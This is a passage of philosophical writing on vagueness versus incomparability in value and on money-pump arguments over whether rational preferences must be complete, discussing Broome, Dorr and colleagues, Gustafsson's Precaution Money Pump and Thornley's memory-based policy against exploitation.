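Broome defends a more ambitious claim, that vagueness and incomparability cannot both occur in the same comparison. He first argued for it in the 1990s and returned to it in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz. To follow his reasoning, we can compare the musical career M with a long series of legal careers, each paying a dollar more than the last. The first is definitely worse than M and the last is definitely better. If some careers in the middle are incomparable with M, and "better" is also vague, the series has five bands.

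| Pay in the legal career | Is it better than M? | Is M better than it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| very high | yes | no |
| high | indeterminate | no |
| middling | no | no |
| low | no | indeterminate |
| very low | no | yes |

Broome's collapsing principle applies to any comparative, such as "redder", "heavier" or "better". Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, states it with "Fer" standing for any such word: x is Fer than y whenever "y is Fer than x" is false and "x is Fer than y" is not. For a legal career with high pay, it is false that M is better and not false that the legal career is better. The principle therefore implies that the legal career is better, so the "indeterminate" in that row has to become "yes". By the same reasoning, M is better than the legal careers with low pay.

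The gap now has exact edges, so at some salary one more dollar turns a legal career that is definitely not better than M into one that definitely is. Since "better" isn't that precise, Broome abandons the gap. That leaves a single middle band of salaries in which it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better and also indeterminate whether M is. The principle does not apply in that band, because neither claim is false.

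Part of the principle's appeal is that there is some case for calling the well-paid legal career better than M, and none for calling M better. It seems odd that this advantage isn't enough to make the legal career better. But Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle yields a contradiction from any borderline case, so it is either false or, if there are no borderline cases, empty.

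Broome retells one of Elson's counterexamples. Elson likes to take his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. Since all countries that are not large are equally good for Elson, France must be definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

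Broome accepts this counterexample, but he calls the property contrived and thinks the principle may still be true in common cases. A counterexample from Dorr and colleagues, who agree with him that there are no gaps, makes this harder to maintain because it uses "heavier", a very ordinary comparative. Suppose we are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. It also implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some but not all of the crown, which is certainly false.

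Gustafsson rejects Elson's claim that the principle rules out borderline cases, but still finds the principle implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker principle, on which x need only be Fer than y or equally F. This version avoids the holiday example, because it allows France to be exactly as good as Ireland, and it still excludes gaps. Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz has built a formal model of value relations that allows both vagueness and several kinds of incommensurability, so the two are at least consistent with each other.

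Broome's other argument does not use the principle. As pay rises through the middle of the series, the legal career seems to get better relative to M. Vagueness explains this, because each rise makes the legal career better than M on a few more sharpenings. Inside a gap, however, every legal career has the same standing, because each is definitely not better than M and definitely not worse. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, since a defender of gaps could grade the careers in some other way. One obvious way is by how much more each would have to pay before it was better than M.

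### The grammar of comparatives

Dorr and colleagues give a different argument for universal comparability, based on language. They defend the principle that if we can assess how F each of two things is, one must be at least as F as the other. They treat this as part of the logic of "more", "-er" and "as", like the transitivity of "better than". The principle rules out Chang's parity as well as incomparability.

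Part of their evidence is a set of inferences that everyone seems to make. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, then Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. Papers and fun vary in many respects, so we should expect some of them to be incomparable. But if two papers were incomparable, the premise about them would be true and the conclusion false, and the same goes for fun. One might reply that "as good as" assumes that the two things are comparable, but "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" is acceptable even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, and nobody would object that the speaker had assumed the papers were comparable.

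A defender of gaps may feel that these inferences are too close to the conclusion to be good evidence for it. That objection is harder to make against the second argument, which relies on what Dorr and colleagues call Strong Monotonicity: if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose that L+ is just good enough to be a good career and that L just misses. If M is a good career, it is better than L. If M is not a good career, L+ is better than M. The small-improvement argument requires M to be in a gap with both L and L+, but in either case it is not.

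Defenders of gaps could reply that no gap straddles the line between good careers and the rest. Since the same argument works for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", they would need many such lines, with every gap confined between two of them. It's hard to see why the difficulty of weighing pay against purpose should disappear at each line. They could instead give up Strong Monotonicity, but then they would have to explain why it seems so obvious. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) disputes these arguments and maintains that some things may be incomparable in value. The linguistic evidence is still a real difficulty for defenders of gaps, at least if they want to state their view with the ordinary word "better".

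In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) extend the argument to preference. They say that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, and that some languages, such as Irish, have no ordinary verb for "prefer" and use a comparative instead. Since "likes more" follows the logic of comparatives, they conclude that everyone who has any preferences about two options either prefers one or is indifferent. This conclusion covers irrational people too, so it is much stronger than the completeness axiom as a standard of rationality.

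The argument also implies that nobody can have intransitive preferences, because "likes more" is transitive. The candidate with the dean's three contracts would be impossible rather than irrational. Dorr and colleagues accept this. They advise readers who cannot believe that preferences are complete to reject the link between preferring and liking more, not the logic of comparatives. Rejecting the link seems reasonable for decision theory, which can define preference by its role in choice.

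### Ignorance and the fully informed chooser

According to the purely epistemic version of the rival view, either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which of these is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2022 paper by Forrester for the suggestion that options that seem incommensurable may be comparable, though the knowledge needed to rank them could be difficult or even impossible to get.

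Some choices are hard because the chooser lacks information. A chooser who learns that the law firm is about to go bankrupt will stop hesitating. But ignorance doesn't easily explain why someone who already knows the pay, the hours, the colleagues and how each life would feel still can't rank the careers. As Andersson and Herlitz say in their introduction, further study and expert advice won't tell us whether music is a higher art than sculpture. If anything remains unknown, it is the correct weight of one consideration against another, and it's unclear what would make one exact weight correct.

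Parfit's claim that a person who knew all the facts would know the comparison to be imprecise assumes that there is no further fact about which option is better. A defender of the epistemic view can reply that someone who doesn't know the ranking doesn't know all the facts. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, take the same view of ordinary vague words and hold that one particular hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, though nobody can discover which. Dorr and colleagues argue that a single correct weighting of pay against purpose is no more incredible than a single cent that turns a career into a good one. The analogy is fair, but many people find both claims incredible.

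If the epistemic version is applied to preferences, the unknown fact would be about the chooser's own mind. Dorr and colleagues think that people mistake not knowing what they prefer for having no preference, and we can be wrong about what we want. But Gustafsson holds that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking when comparing the options. If he is right, someone who compares them with all the information and arrives at no ranking has no hidden preference to discover. The epistemic version would then be more plausible about the value of careers than about preferences.

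### Why the reading matters for money pumps

Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the success of the standard argument that rational preferences are transitive depends on whether the chooser has a gap or an indeterminate preference, even though the chooser hesitates in both cases. The example is again a career as a clarinettist and a career in law, where it seems reasonable not to judge either to be at least as preferred as the other. This can be interpreted as showing that rational preferences may be incomplete or that they may be indeterminate. According to Gustafsson, the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

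The reason is easiest to see with complete but intransitive preferences. A chooser who strictly prefers L+ to L but is indifferent between M and each of them can also, without violating these preferences, swap L+ for M and then M for L. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, we need the premise that rational preferences never permit every step of such a loss.

Under maximality, a chooser whose preferences are transitive but have gaps may make the same swaps. So if gaps are rational, the premise is false, and we can't use it against the intransitive chooser.

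Suppose instead that the chooser's preferences must be complete and transitive, but that it is indeterminate where M belongs in the ranking. On any sharpening, the first swap is permissible only if the chooser likes M at least as much as L+, and the second only if they like L at least as much as M. Both swaps are therefore permissible only if the chooser likes L at least as much as L+, which is false on every sharpening. So a chooser who makes both swaps has definitely gone against their own preferences at least once, although it may be indeterminate which swap was the mistake. The premise still holds, and so does the argument for transitivity that depends on it.

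This doesn't prevent the loss, because a chooser with indeterminate preferences can be just as unsure at each step and end up in the same worse-paid job. But the fault now lies in the choices rather than the preferences. The result also doesn't affect some money pumps. A forcing pump, such as the dean's three contracts, needs only the weaker premise that rational preferences never require a loss. The two swaps aren't a counterexample to this premise, because the chooser with gaps could have kept L+.

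Broome uses a similar case to argue that vagueness also gives a better account of value. In Sartre's example, a student in occupied France must choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. Broome supposes that on the first day the student could leave by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. If staying is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to leaving by either route, each decision is permissible, and the comparisons themselves give no stronger reason against leaving on the second day than on the first. If the comparisons are only vague, neither decision is definitely permissible, and the case for staying is stronger on the second day, because leaving by the dangerous route is better than staying under fewer sharpenings than leaving by the safe route is.

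Gustafsson's 2016 result shows what would follow if rational preferences had to be complete, but it does not show that they have to be. Someone who thinks the clarinettist's hesitation reveals a permissible gap in preferences can accept every inference in this argument for transitivity but reject it as unsound because it assumes completeness.

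## The money-pump argument that rationality requires completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends the four axioms of expected utility theory. He defends completeness without relying on the other three axioms, but his defences of transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, the other three arguments depend on an unsupported assumption.

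A money-pump argument for completeness has to describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent with a preferential gap would be money-pumped. The agent has to know every offer in advance because, as Gustafsson says, losing out to someone with more knowledge need not be a sign of irrationality.

### Two swaps and a lost dollar

In the simplest version, which Gustafsson credits to a 1997 suggestion by Chang, a broker makes two offers to a chooser who holds a contract with the law firm. The first is to swap it for a contract with the orchestra, and the second is to swap that for the legal contract with a dollar less in lifetime pay. A chooser who accepts both offers has the same job as before but earns a dollar less.

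This can happen only if the gap survives the loss of the dollar, because a chooser who strictly preferred music to the soured legal career would refuse the second swap. By stipulation, a gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options, but that option might be music rather than law. Gustafsson therefore assumes that insensitivity to souring is symmetrical, so a gap that survives a slight worsening of one option also survives some slight worsening of the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about the comparison, and if that perplexity can remain after a small loss on one side, it should be able to remain after a small loss on the other.

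That is plausible for careers, but less plausible when someone cannot compare existing with never having existed, because never having existed seems to have no slightly worse version. Gustafsson excludes this case by restricting expected utility theory to outcomes that could figure in a decision the agent might face.

At the second offer, the chooser has a gap between music and law minus $1, so neither accepting nor refusing is irrational. At the first offer, the chooser therefore can't rule out either result. One of the two possible results is music, which they don't disprefer to law, so it seems that accepting the first swap isn't irrational either. But the chooser's preferences don't require either swap, which makes the pump non-forcing. (Gustafsson says that each swap is "not irrational" rather than "permitted", because he thinks that an option in a gap is neither permitted nor prohibited.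 The argument does not depend on this.)

The broker would be unwise to rely on this scheme, because a chooser who accepts the first swap may refuse the second and keep the orchestra's contract. The broker has then swapped contracts without collecting a dollar, which isn't against the chooser's interest and may not be in the broker's. The dean with three contracts was in a stronger position because, once he put his offers in the right order, the candidate couldn't follow those preferences without paying.

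### Which swap is the mistake?

A chooser who accepts both swaps seems to have made a mistake. Gustafsson holds that rationality requires people never to knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free, and the two swaps together violate this requirement. He then argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational, provided that the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. He calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition. He reasons that people can only choose at particular moments, so a requirement that ruled out the pair of swaps but neither swap on its own could never guide the chooser away from the loss. If the requirement instead rules out whichever swap completes the pair, then that swap is irrational, as the principle implies.

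Suppose first that the mistake is the second swap. Before making it, the chooser might reason that their earlier choice was rational, that giving up law was rational only if they were going to keep the music, and that they should therefore refuse. Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction. Gustafsson rejects it because the original legal contract is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost. The remaining options are music and law minus $1, and the chooser prefers neither to the other. Gustafsson is relying on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what can still be reached from there. Defenders of sticking to plans deny this principle.

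The mistake must then be the first swap. Gustafsson thinks that regret also supports this conclusion. Looking back, the chooser has reason to regret turning down law in the first swap, because they prefer it to what they now have. They have no reason to regret turning down music in the second, because they don't prefer music to what they now have.

Gustafsson argued in 2016 that the first swap is a mistake only when the second follows it, so it would have been acceptable if the chooser had gone on to keep the music. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what the agent does later. He accepts that an agent's *beliefs* about later choices can affect what is rational now, but denies that the later choices themselves can. If two choosers with the same beliefs and preferences both make the first swap, and then one makes the second swap while the other keeps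 the music, the first swap was irrational either for both of them or for neither.

From these steps Gustafsson derives a principle he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies to an agent who can either take X now or move on to a later choice between Y and a soured version of X. If the agent prefers X to the soured version, does not prefer Y to the soured version, and knows what the later choice will be, then the agent must take X now.

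To reach this general form, he needs a slightly stronger premise than the one about paying for what one could have kept. He has to assume that it is irrational to turn down X and then choose a soured X, even if the agent never owned X. This seems a small step, because if it is foolish to sell a contract and buy it back at a worse salary, it is almost as foolish to decline the contract and then accept it at the worse salary.

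Gustafsson also defends a broader version of the principle, which he calls precautionary backward induction, though he regards his argument for it as slightly less conclusive. Backward induction means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account now. In the precautionary version, the agent considers every result that an option could lead to through later choices that aren't irrational. Choosing one option over another is irrational if some result of the first is worse than some result of the second, and no result of the second is worse than any result of the first. In the two-swap pump, giving up law might lead to law minus $1, which is worse than law, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to law. So the agent should refuse the first swap.

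### The pump that forces a payment

A chooser who follows the precaution principle keeps the legal contract and is safe from the two-swap pump. This defence fails against a different pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond (1988). Its first step leads to a choice either between music and law minus $1 or between law and music minus $1. On both branches, the chooser might end up with a soured version of something available unsoured on the other, so caution doesn't help. But this pump doesn't force a loss either, and the broker may again only exchange one contract for another.

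Gustafsson's own pump, the Precaution Money Pump, is designed to exploit an agent *because* the agent is cautious. It requires the gap to survive a few more sourings. With L and M as before, let L− and L−− be the legal career with one and two dollars less in lifetime pay, and M− the musical career with a dollar less. By applying the assumptions about souring repeatedly, Gustafsson obtains these preferences:

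- L ≻ L− ≻ L−−, and M ≻ M−
- M ∥ L, M ∥ L− and M ∥ L−−
- L ∥ M−

The dollar amounts are illustrative, and much smaller losses would work just as well. The chooser starts with the contract for L and knows that the broker will make up to four offers, in the order below.

| Offer | If the chooser accepts | If the chooser refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | law minus $1, and the offers end | the broker makes the second offer |
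| second | law minus $2, and the offers end | the broker makes the third offer |
| third | music, and the offers end | the broker makes the fourth offer |
| fourth | music minus $1 | law, at the original salary |

We can work out what a cautious chooser will do by starting with the fourth and last offer, which is between music minus $1 and law. The chooser has a preferential gap between these options, so they might take either.

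At the third offer, the chooser can take music now, or refuse and end up with either law or music minus $1. The chooser prefers music to music minus $1 and doesn't prefer law to music, so the precaution principle requires the chooser to accept.

At the second offer, the chooser predicts this, so the choice is effectively between law minus $2 and music. There is also a preferential gap between these, and the chooser might take either.

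At the first offer, the chooser can take law minus $1, or refuse and end up with either law minus $2 or music. Law minus $2 is a soured version of law minus $1, and the chooser doesn't prefer music to law minus $1, so the precaution principle again requires them to take law minus $1. They have then paid a dollar for the legal career, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing because, on this reasoning, the chooser has no acceptable alternative to paying at the first offer.

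An agent whose preferences are complete and transitive can't get into this position. The pump requires that the agent doesn't strictly prefer L to M−, and doesn't strictly prefer M to L−−. If the agent's preferences are complete, the first condition implies that it considers M− at least as good as L. But the agent strictly prefers M to M− and L to L−−, so by transitivity it must strictly prefer M to L−−, which contradicts the second condition.

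The pump also catches some agents whose preferences are complete but intransitive, such as Gustafsson's traveller, who claims to be indifferent between Austin and either of the two Boston trips. If the traveller remains indifferent after a dollar's difference in the price of Austin and a second dollar's difference in the price of Boston, the precaution principle leads the traveller through the same steps to the same payment. The pump exploits insensitivity to small losses, and it counts against gaps because they have this insensitivity by stipulation.

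Gustafsson describes a way to make the chooser lose much more than a dollar. If the chooser's preferences are robust to small differences in money, the broker can first offer to go away for a large sum and threaten that, if the chooser refuses, a long series of such pumps will follow, with gradually smaller payments. The chooser, applying the same cautious reasoning from the last pump back to the first, then pays the large sum.

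### Reasoning about points the chooser should never reach

The backward reasoning has a familiar weakness. If refusing the first offer is irrational, then anyone who faces the third has already chosen irrationally. So it isn't obvious that the chooser, when considering the first offer, should assume they would be rational at the third. As Gustafsson points out, someone who has already chosen irrationally may have good reason to stop trusting their own future choices.

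This worry is easy to answer for some of Gustafsson's pumps, including the revised version of the dean's offers, because every choice that backward induction prescribes in them ends the series. In the Precaution Money Pump, however, the chooser may refuse the second offer and continue. Gustafsson therefore gives a separate proof for this pump, assuming only that the chooser stays rational, and trusts their own rationality, at offers they could reach without making an irrational choice.

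Suppose the chooser could reach all four offers without making an irrational choice. The reasoning above then holds at the last two offers, so it is irrational to refuse the third. But refusing the third offer is the only way to reach the fourth, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose instead that the chooser could reach the third offer, but not the fourth, without making an irrational choice. Then refusing the third offer must be irrational, and the chooser would take music there. At the second offer they might take either law minus $2 or music, so the precaution principle rules out refusing the first. But the chooser must refuse the first offer to reach the third, so this supposition also leads to a contradiction.

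The remaining possibility is that the chooser could reach the second offer without making an irrational choice, but could not rationally refuse it. The chooser would then accept the second offer and get law minus $2. Refusing the first offer would therefore mean getting law minus $2 instead of law minus $1, which is irrational. So the chooser must accept the first offer and pay.

This answers the worry about trust. The proof uses the precaution principle in its first two steps, so it gives that principle no extra support.

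### What the argument assumes

The complete argument has ten assumptions, all of which Gustafsson lists.

| Assumption | What it amounts to |
| --- | --- |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | Every gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. This is a stipulation about what counts as a gap. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | A gap that survives some souring of one option also survives some souring of the other. |
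| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay, knowingly, for what one could have kept for free. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to turn down an option and then, as one knew one could, choose a soured version of it. |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, any irrational series of choices includes an irrational choice. |
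| Decision-Tree Separability | What is rational at a point of choice depends only on what can still be reached from there. |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | What is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |
| Backward induction | Agents take their predicted later choices into account, at least where they can get to those choices without irrationality. |
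| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they would force an otherwise rational agent to choose irrationally. |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone could face the four offers. |

Three of these assumptions (Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence) serve only to support the precaution principle. Gustafsson notes that anyone who accepts that principle outright can drop them.

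Most of the other assumptions are hard to object to. The possibility of the pump, for instance, requires only a broker who can make the offers on schedule. But the list shows how this argument differs from the expected utility theorem. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced AI systems would satisfy the axioms, points out that one can prove a theorem of that kind without substantive assumptions, whereas the conclusion of a money-pump argument depends on assumptions that may well be false. The essay also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Gustafsson is arguing for the first claim. The four-offer pump gives little support to the second, because an agent that had gaps but didn't follow the precaution principle could refuse all four offers and lose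 nothing.

### The case against the precaution principle

The cautious chooser's loss is strange because nothing in their preferences favors giving up law. They can refuse every offer without going against those preferences, and if they do, they keep the original contract.

The dean's candidate, by contrast, could keep the professorship in the revised pump only by refusing a contract they strictly preferred to it. This difference matters for an objection Gustafsson considers in connection with cyclic preferences, which is that paying at the start isn't a sign of irrationality, because the candidate can't make their future self refuse the later offers. He replies that the argument is directed at the candidate's preferences, not their first choice, and that their cyclic preferences prevent them from keeping the professorship without paying. This reply works less well for the career chooser.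 The precaution principle makes law unavailable to them by requiring them to take music at the third offer, so a defender of gaps can reasonably blame the principle instead of the gap.

The principle is difficult to test on agents without gaps in their preferences, because for them it is redundant. Suppose that an agent with complete and transitive preferences doesn't prefer Y to a soured version of X. The soured X must then be at least as good as Y, and X must be better than both. An agent with foresight would therefore take X without any special principle of caution. Among agents with transitive preferences, the principle makes a difference only to those with gaps, whose rationality is in dispute.

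The precaution principle can have surprising results for those agents. Suppose the student in Broome's version of Sartre's example knows that the safe route will be open only on the first day and the dangerous one only on the second, and that he has a preferential gap between staying with his mother and leaving by either route. Leaving by the dangerous route is a soured version of leaving by the safe one, and he doesn't prefer staying to leaving by the dangerous route. The principle therefore requires him to leave on the first day. If the borders were going to close that night, he could rationally stay with his mother. It seems odd that an extra chance to leave, which he is free to ignore, makes staying irrational.

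Gustafsson could answer that the extra chance matters because the student can't rule out taking it. That is a fair answer if the student has no idea what he will do. Even then, the claim that waiting has no potential upside is questionable. Gustafsson makes this claim about the two-swap pump because the chooser doesn't strictly prefer any possible result of the first swap to law. But that is true only because the chooser doesn't rank law against music, which doesn't show that music isn't an improvement in some sense that matters to them.

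We can make this more precise with a model Rabinowicz uses, in which an agent with incomplete preferences is undecided between several complete rankings. Suppose there are two rankings, with the utilities below, and that an agent who gives up law is equally likely to end up with music or with law minus $1.

| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| law | 10 | 10 |
| law minus $1 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
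| music | 11 | 9 |
| giving up law (average of the two results) | 10.495 | 9.495 |

Giving up law is better than keeping it on the first ranking and worse on the second. The rankings disagree about this first swap just as they disagree about the two careers, so they don't generally favour caution. This weakens the simpler argument that caution has no downside, but it doesn't refute Gustafsson's derivation of the precaution principle, which doesn't use probabilities.

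### The chooser who is sure what they will do

Caution seems even less necessary for someone who knows how they will choose later. Suppose the chooser always follows a tie-breaking rule of choosing music whenever a legal job and a musical one are in a gap. They are certain that once they hold the orchestra's contract, they will refuse to swap it for law minus $1. They can then treat the first swap as simply exchanging law for music, which does not seem irrational. The precaution principle still forbids it. Teddy Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz both discussed such tie-breaking rules in 2000.

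Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about what the agent believes, so its premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain of choosing music. He suspects that the objection gets its appeal from a similar one, that someone who is certain of following a rule would be irrational to break it. If that were right, the second swap would be the irrational one, and the argument for precaution would fail. But this view contradicts decision-tree separability, because the agent's preferences between the two remaining options don't rule out either of them. He postpones that dispute to his discussion of agents who stick to their plans.

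The first part of this reply is right about the structure of the derivation, but when an argument's conclusion looks false, we can also doubt its premises. In the derivation, we imagine that the chooser, though certain of keeping the music, takes law minus $1 after all. Their beliefs and preferences up to that point are the same as before. Gustafsson concludes that the first swap was irrational, and therefore that it is also irrational in the ordinary case where the chooser keeps the music as expected. But we could instead say that in the imagined case the first swap was reasonable given what the chooser expected, the second was not irrational given the remaining options, and the chooser had good reason not to foresee the resulting loss.

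Rabinowicz has made a version of this point against the Principle of Rational Decomposition. In his example, the agent is undecided between a ranking on which music is best and one on which it is worst. The first swap is acceptable because music beats law on one ranking, and the second is acceptable because law minus $1 beats music on the other. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, because law beats law minus $1 on both rankings. Gustafsson objected that Rabinowicz judges each swap as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz then suggested adding that the agent is wrongly confident of keeping the music. Gustafsson answers that his main argument still applies to the amended case, since the irrationality of the pair would never guide the agent away from completing it.

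That answer makes it hard to believe in a requirement that applies to the two swaps together but to neither separately. Gustafsson avoids such a requirement by holding that one of the swaps is irrational. The alternative is to give up the claim that the pair is always irrational, and to accept that a rational agent who is wrong about their own future choices can sometimes lose a dollar. The drawback is that paying for what you could have kept for free looks like a clear case of irrationality when you know every offer in advance. But the confident chooser did know every offer, and was mistaken only about how they would respond to one of them.

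Gustafsson might object that the chooser wasn't justified in being so confident, since nothing in their preferences favours music over law minus $1. But people are often justified in being confident about choices that their preferences leave open. Someone who has taken the same seat at breakfast for twenty years can be sure of taking it tomorrow, even if they have no preference between it and the one opposite. If such certainty can make the first swap rational, the precaution principle is false as a general rule, and a chooser with gaps and a reliable tie-breaking rule can refuse the broker's first offer without violating any requirement of rationality. A defender of gaps can say all this and still accept that only the options still open matter at the second swap.

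## Whether planning and memory protect an agent with gaps

A habit of choosing music protects a chooser whose only gap is between law and music, but a more general rule would protect them whatever the goods were. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed one in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which is that an agent should never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. The agent only has to remember what it has turned down. In the two-swap pump, a chooser who has swapped law for music has turned down law, so they will refuse to swap the music for law minus $1, which they like less than law.

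### The policy in the four-offer pump

Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is the harder test. The broker offers law minus $1, law minus $2, music, and music minus $1, in that order, and a chooser who refuses all four keeps law.

We again start with the last offer. A chooser who reaches it has refused music. They strictly prefer music to music minus $1, so the policy rules out taking music minus $1. They keep law, which the policy allows because law is better than either of the soured versions they refused and is in a gap with music.

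At the third offer, refusing music can therefore lead only to law, so the precaution principle no longer requires the chooser to take music. They may take it or refuse it, because the two jobs are in a gap. At the second offer, the policy excludes law minus $2, because the chooser has already turned down law minus $1.

The policy doesn't apply at the first offer, because the chooser hasn't turned anything down yet. But with the policy in place, refusing that offer leads to either law or music. Law is better than law minus $1, and music is not worse than it, so precautionary backward induction, the rule under which the chooser paid before, now forbids paying.

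| Offer | With the precaution principle alone | With Thornley's policy added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fourth | music minus $1 or law | law |
| third | music | music or law |
| second | law minus $2, or refuse and get music | refuse, and get music or law |
| first | pay, and get law minus $1 | refuse, and get music or law |

So the chooser either keeps law for free or takes music at the third offer, and doesn't lose a dollar either way. The pump fails because the chooser is sure to take law at the fourth offer.

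A loophole remains for someone who rejects the precaution principle. Suppose the chooser is certain that they will take music at the third offer. They might then see the first offer as a choice between law minus $1 and music, which are in a gap, and take law minus $1. Thornley's policy, as worded, doesn't prevent this because it covers only options turned down earlier. To close the loophole, the chooser has to plan as well as remember: they must compare the results of all the plans available at the start and set aside any plan if they strictly prefer another plan's result.

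### Why the policy never opposes a preference

Thornley argued that the policy never requires an agent to choose against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which offers it will get, and it can use backward induction.

Suppose an agent can either choose X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. An agent with foresight wouldn't go on if it strictly preferred X to both Y and Z. So if it does go on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X by its own strict preferences.

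The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only by excluding one of the two remaining options, say Y, when the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. It excludes Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then strictly prefers X to Z as well. This contradicts what we have just established, that the agent does not strictly prefer X to both remaining options. Thornley says the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

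The example of the candidate with the dean's three contracts shows why the proof needs transitivity. In the revised version of that pump, a candidate who reaches the last offer has already turned down the associate professorship and must choose between the full and assistant professorships. The policy rules out the assistant professorship because the candidate prefers the associate one they turned down. But they also prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, so following the policy would mean choosing against that preference. Thornley's policy is therefore much less attractive for an agent with cyclic preferences than for one with gaps.

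The assumption about advance knowledge is more restrictive than it may look. Suppose the career chooser turns down the law firm to audition for the orchestra, fails the audition, and must then choose between the clerk's job and unemployment. Both are worse than the legal career they turned down, so the policy, taken literally, would exclude them. The audition may still have been a reasonable gamble. The proof doesn't cover this case because the chooser could not know in advance which choice they would face. When outcomes depend on chance, a policy has to compare whole plans, including what the agent will do if things go badly.

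### Gustafsson's reply

*Money-Pump Arguments* has a chapter against resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even where one would have chosen differently without it. The philosopher Edward McClennen is its best-known defender. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions. In one, agents stick to the plan even if they now prefer to abandon it, which Gustafsson considers plainly irrational. In another, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences to favour following it. Gustafsson replies that if agents have to replace their preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational.

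Neither objection applies to Thornley's policy. The chooser at the fourth offer has no preference between law and music minus $1, and need not start preferring law. If someone offered them only those two jobs next year, with no earlier offers to take into account, they could take either.

In online comments on Thornley's essay, Gustafsson identified the policy with another of the six, the Conservative Approach, and said it was not new. Under this approach, an agent who has adopted a plan follows it unless they prefer to do otherwise. Gustafsson credits it to a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz. The two rules differ slightly. If a chooser plans to keep law but takes music at the third offer, they abandon their plan, which the Conservative Approach forbids. Thornley's policy allows it because music isn't worse than anything they have turned down. But both rules forbid a chooser who planned to keep law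 from taking music minus $1 at the fourth offer, and Gustafsson objects to this restriction.

Gustafsson asks why abandoning the plan there would be irrational. When the chooser adopted the plan to keep law, they didn't prefer it to the plan that ends in music minus $1. They presumably rejected the latter only because a third plan, which ended in music at full pay, was better. By the fourth offer that third plan is no longer available, so the reason for rejecting music minus $1 is gone. Taking it would make the earlier refusal of music look foolish, but Gustafsson holds that this doesn't affect what is rational now. If the Conservative Approach is a requirement of rationality, it conflicts with decision-tree separability, because it makes the rational choice between two jobs depend on a third job that the chooser can no longer get.

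Thornley had suggested that artificial agents might be better than people at remembering their past decisions. Gustafsson answered that forgetting was not the problem, because an agent may remember that a better option was once available, but this should not concern it if nothing still available is better than the option it is considering.

Gustafsson discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina in which a closed-off branch of a decision tree seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply picking one. After the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although her situation seems to differ from before only in a branch that is now closed. Gustafsson replies that the outcomes themselves differ, because Abigail getting the treat after a fair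 toss is not the same as Abigail getting it unfairly.

The career chooser could similarly claim that music minus $1 is a worse outcome when one has just refused music at full pay. Gustafsson calls this the Fine-Grained Approach. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has been money-pumped, since by then the better job is a sunk cost. That seems right, or at least it would be odd to defend gaps by appealing to a special dislike of being money-pumped.

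### Breaking a tie and being required to break it

A defender of the policy can answer more simply that the chooser at the fourth offer is only breaking a tie. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choices the agent actually makes. When preferences permit several options, something else has to explain which one the agent picks, such as a social norm or the way the options are presented. The agent's memory of what it has turned down could also explain the choice.

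This also weakens the comparison with sunk costs. In the usual sunk-cost mistake, people let the past override what they now want, as when someone who would rather leave a dull play stays because the ticket was expensive. The chooser who keeps law because they once refused music gives up nothing they prefer to law. They could reasonably have tossed a coin instead, even though a coin toss gives no reason to choose law.

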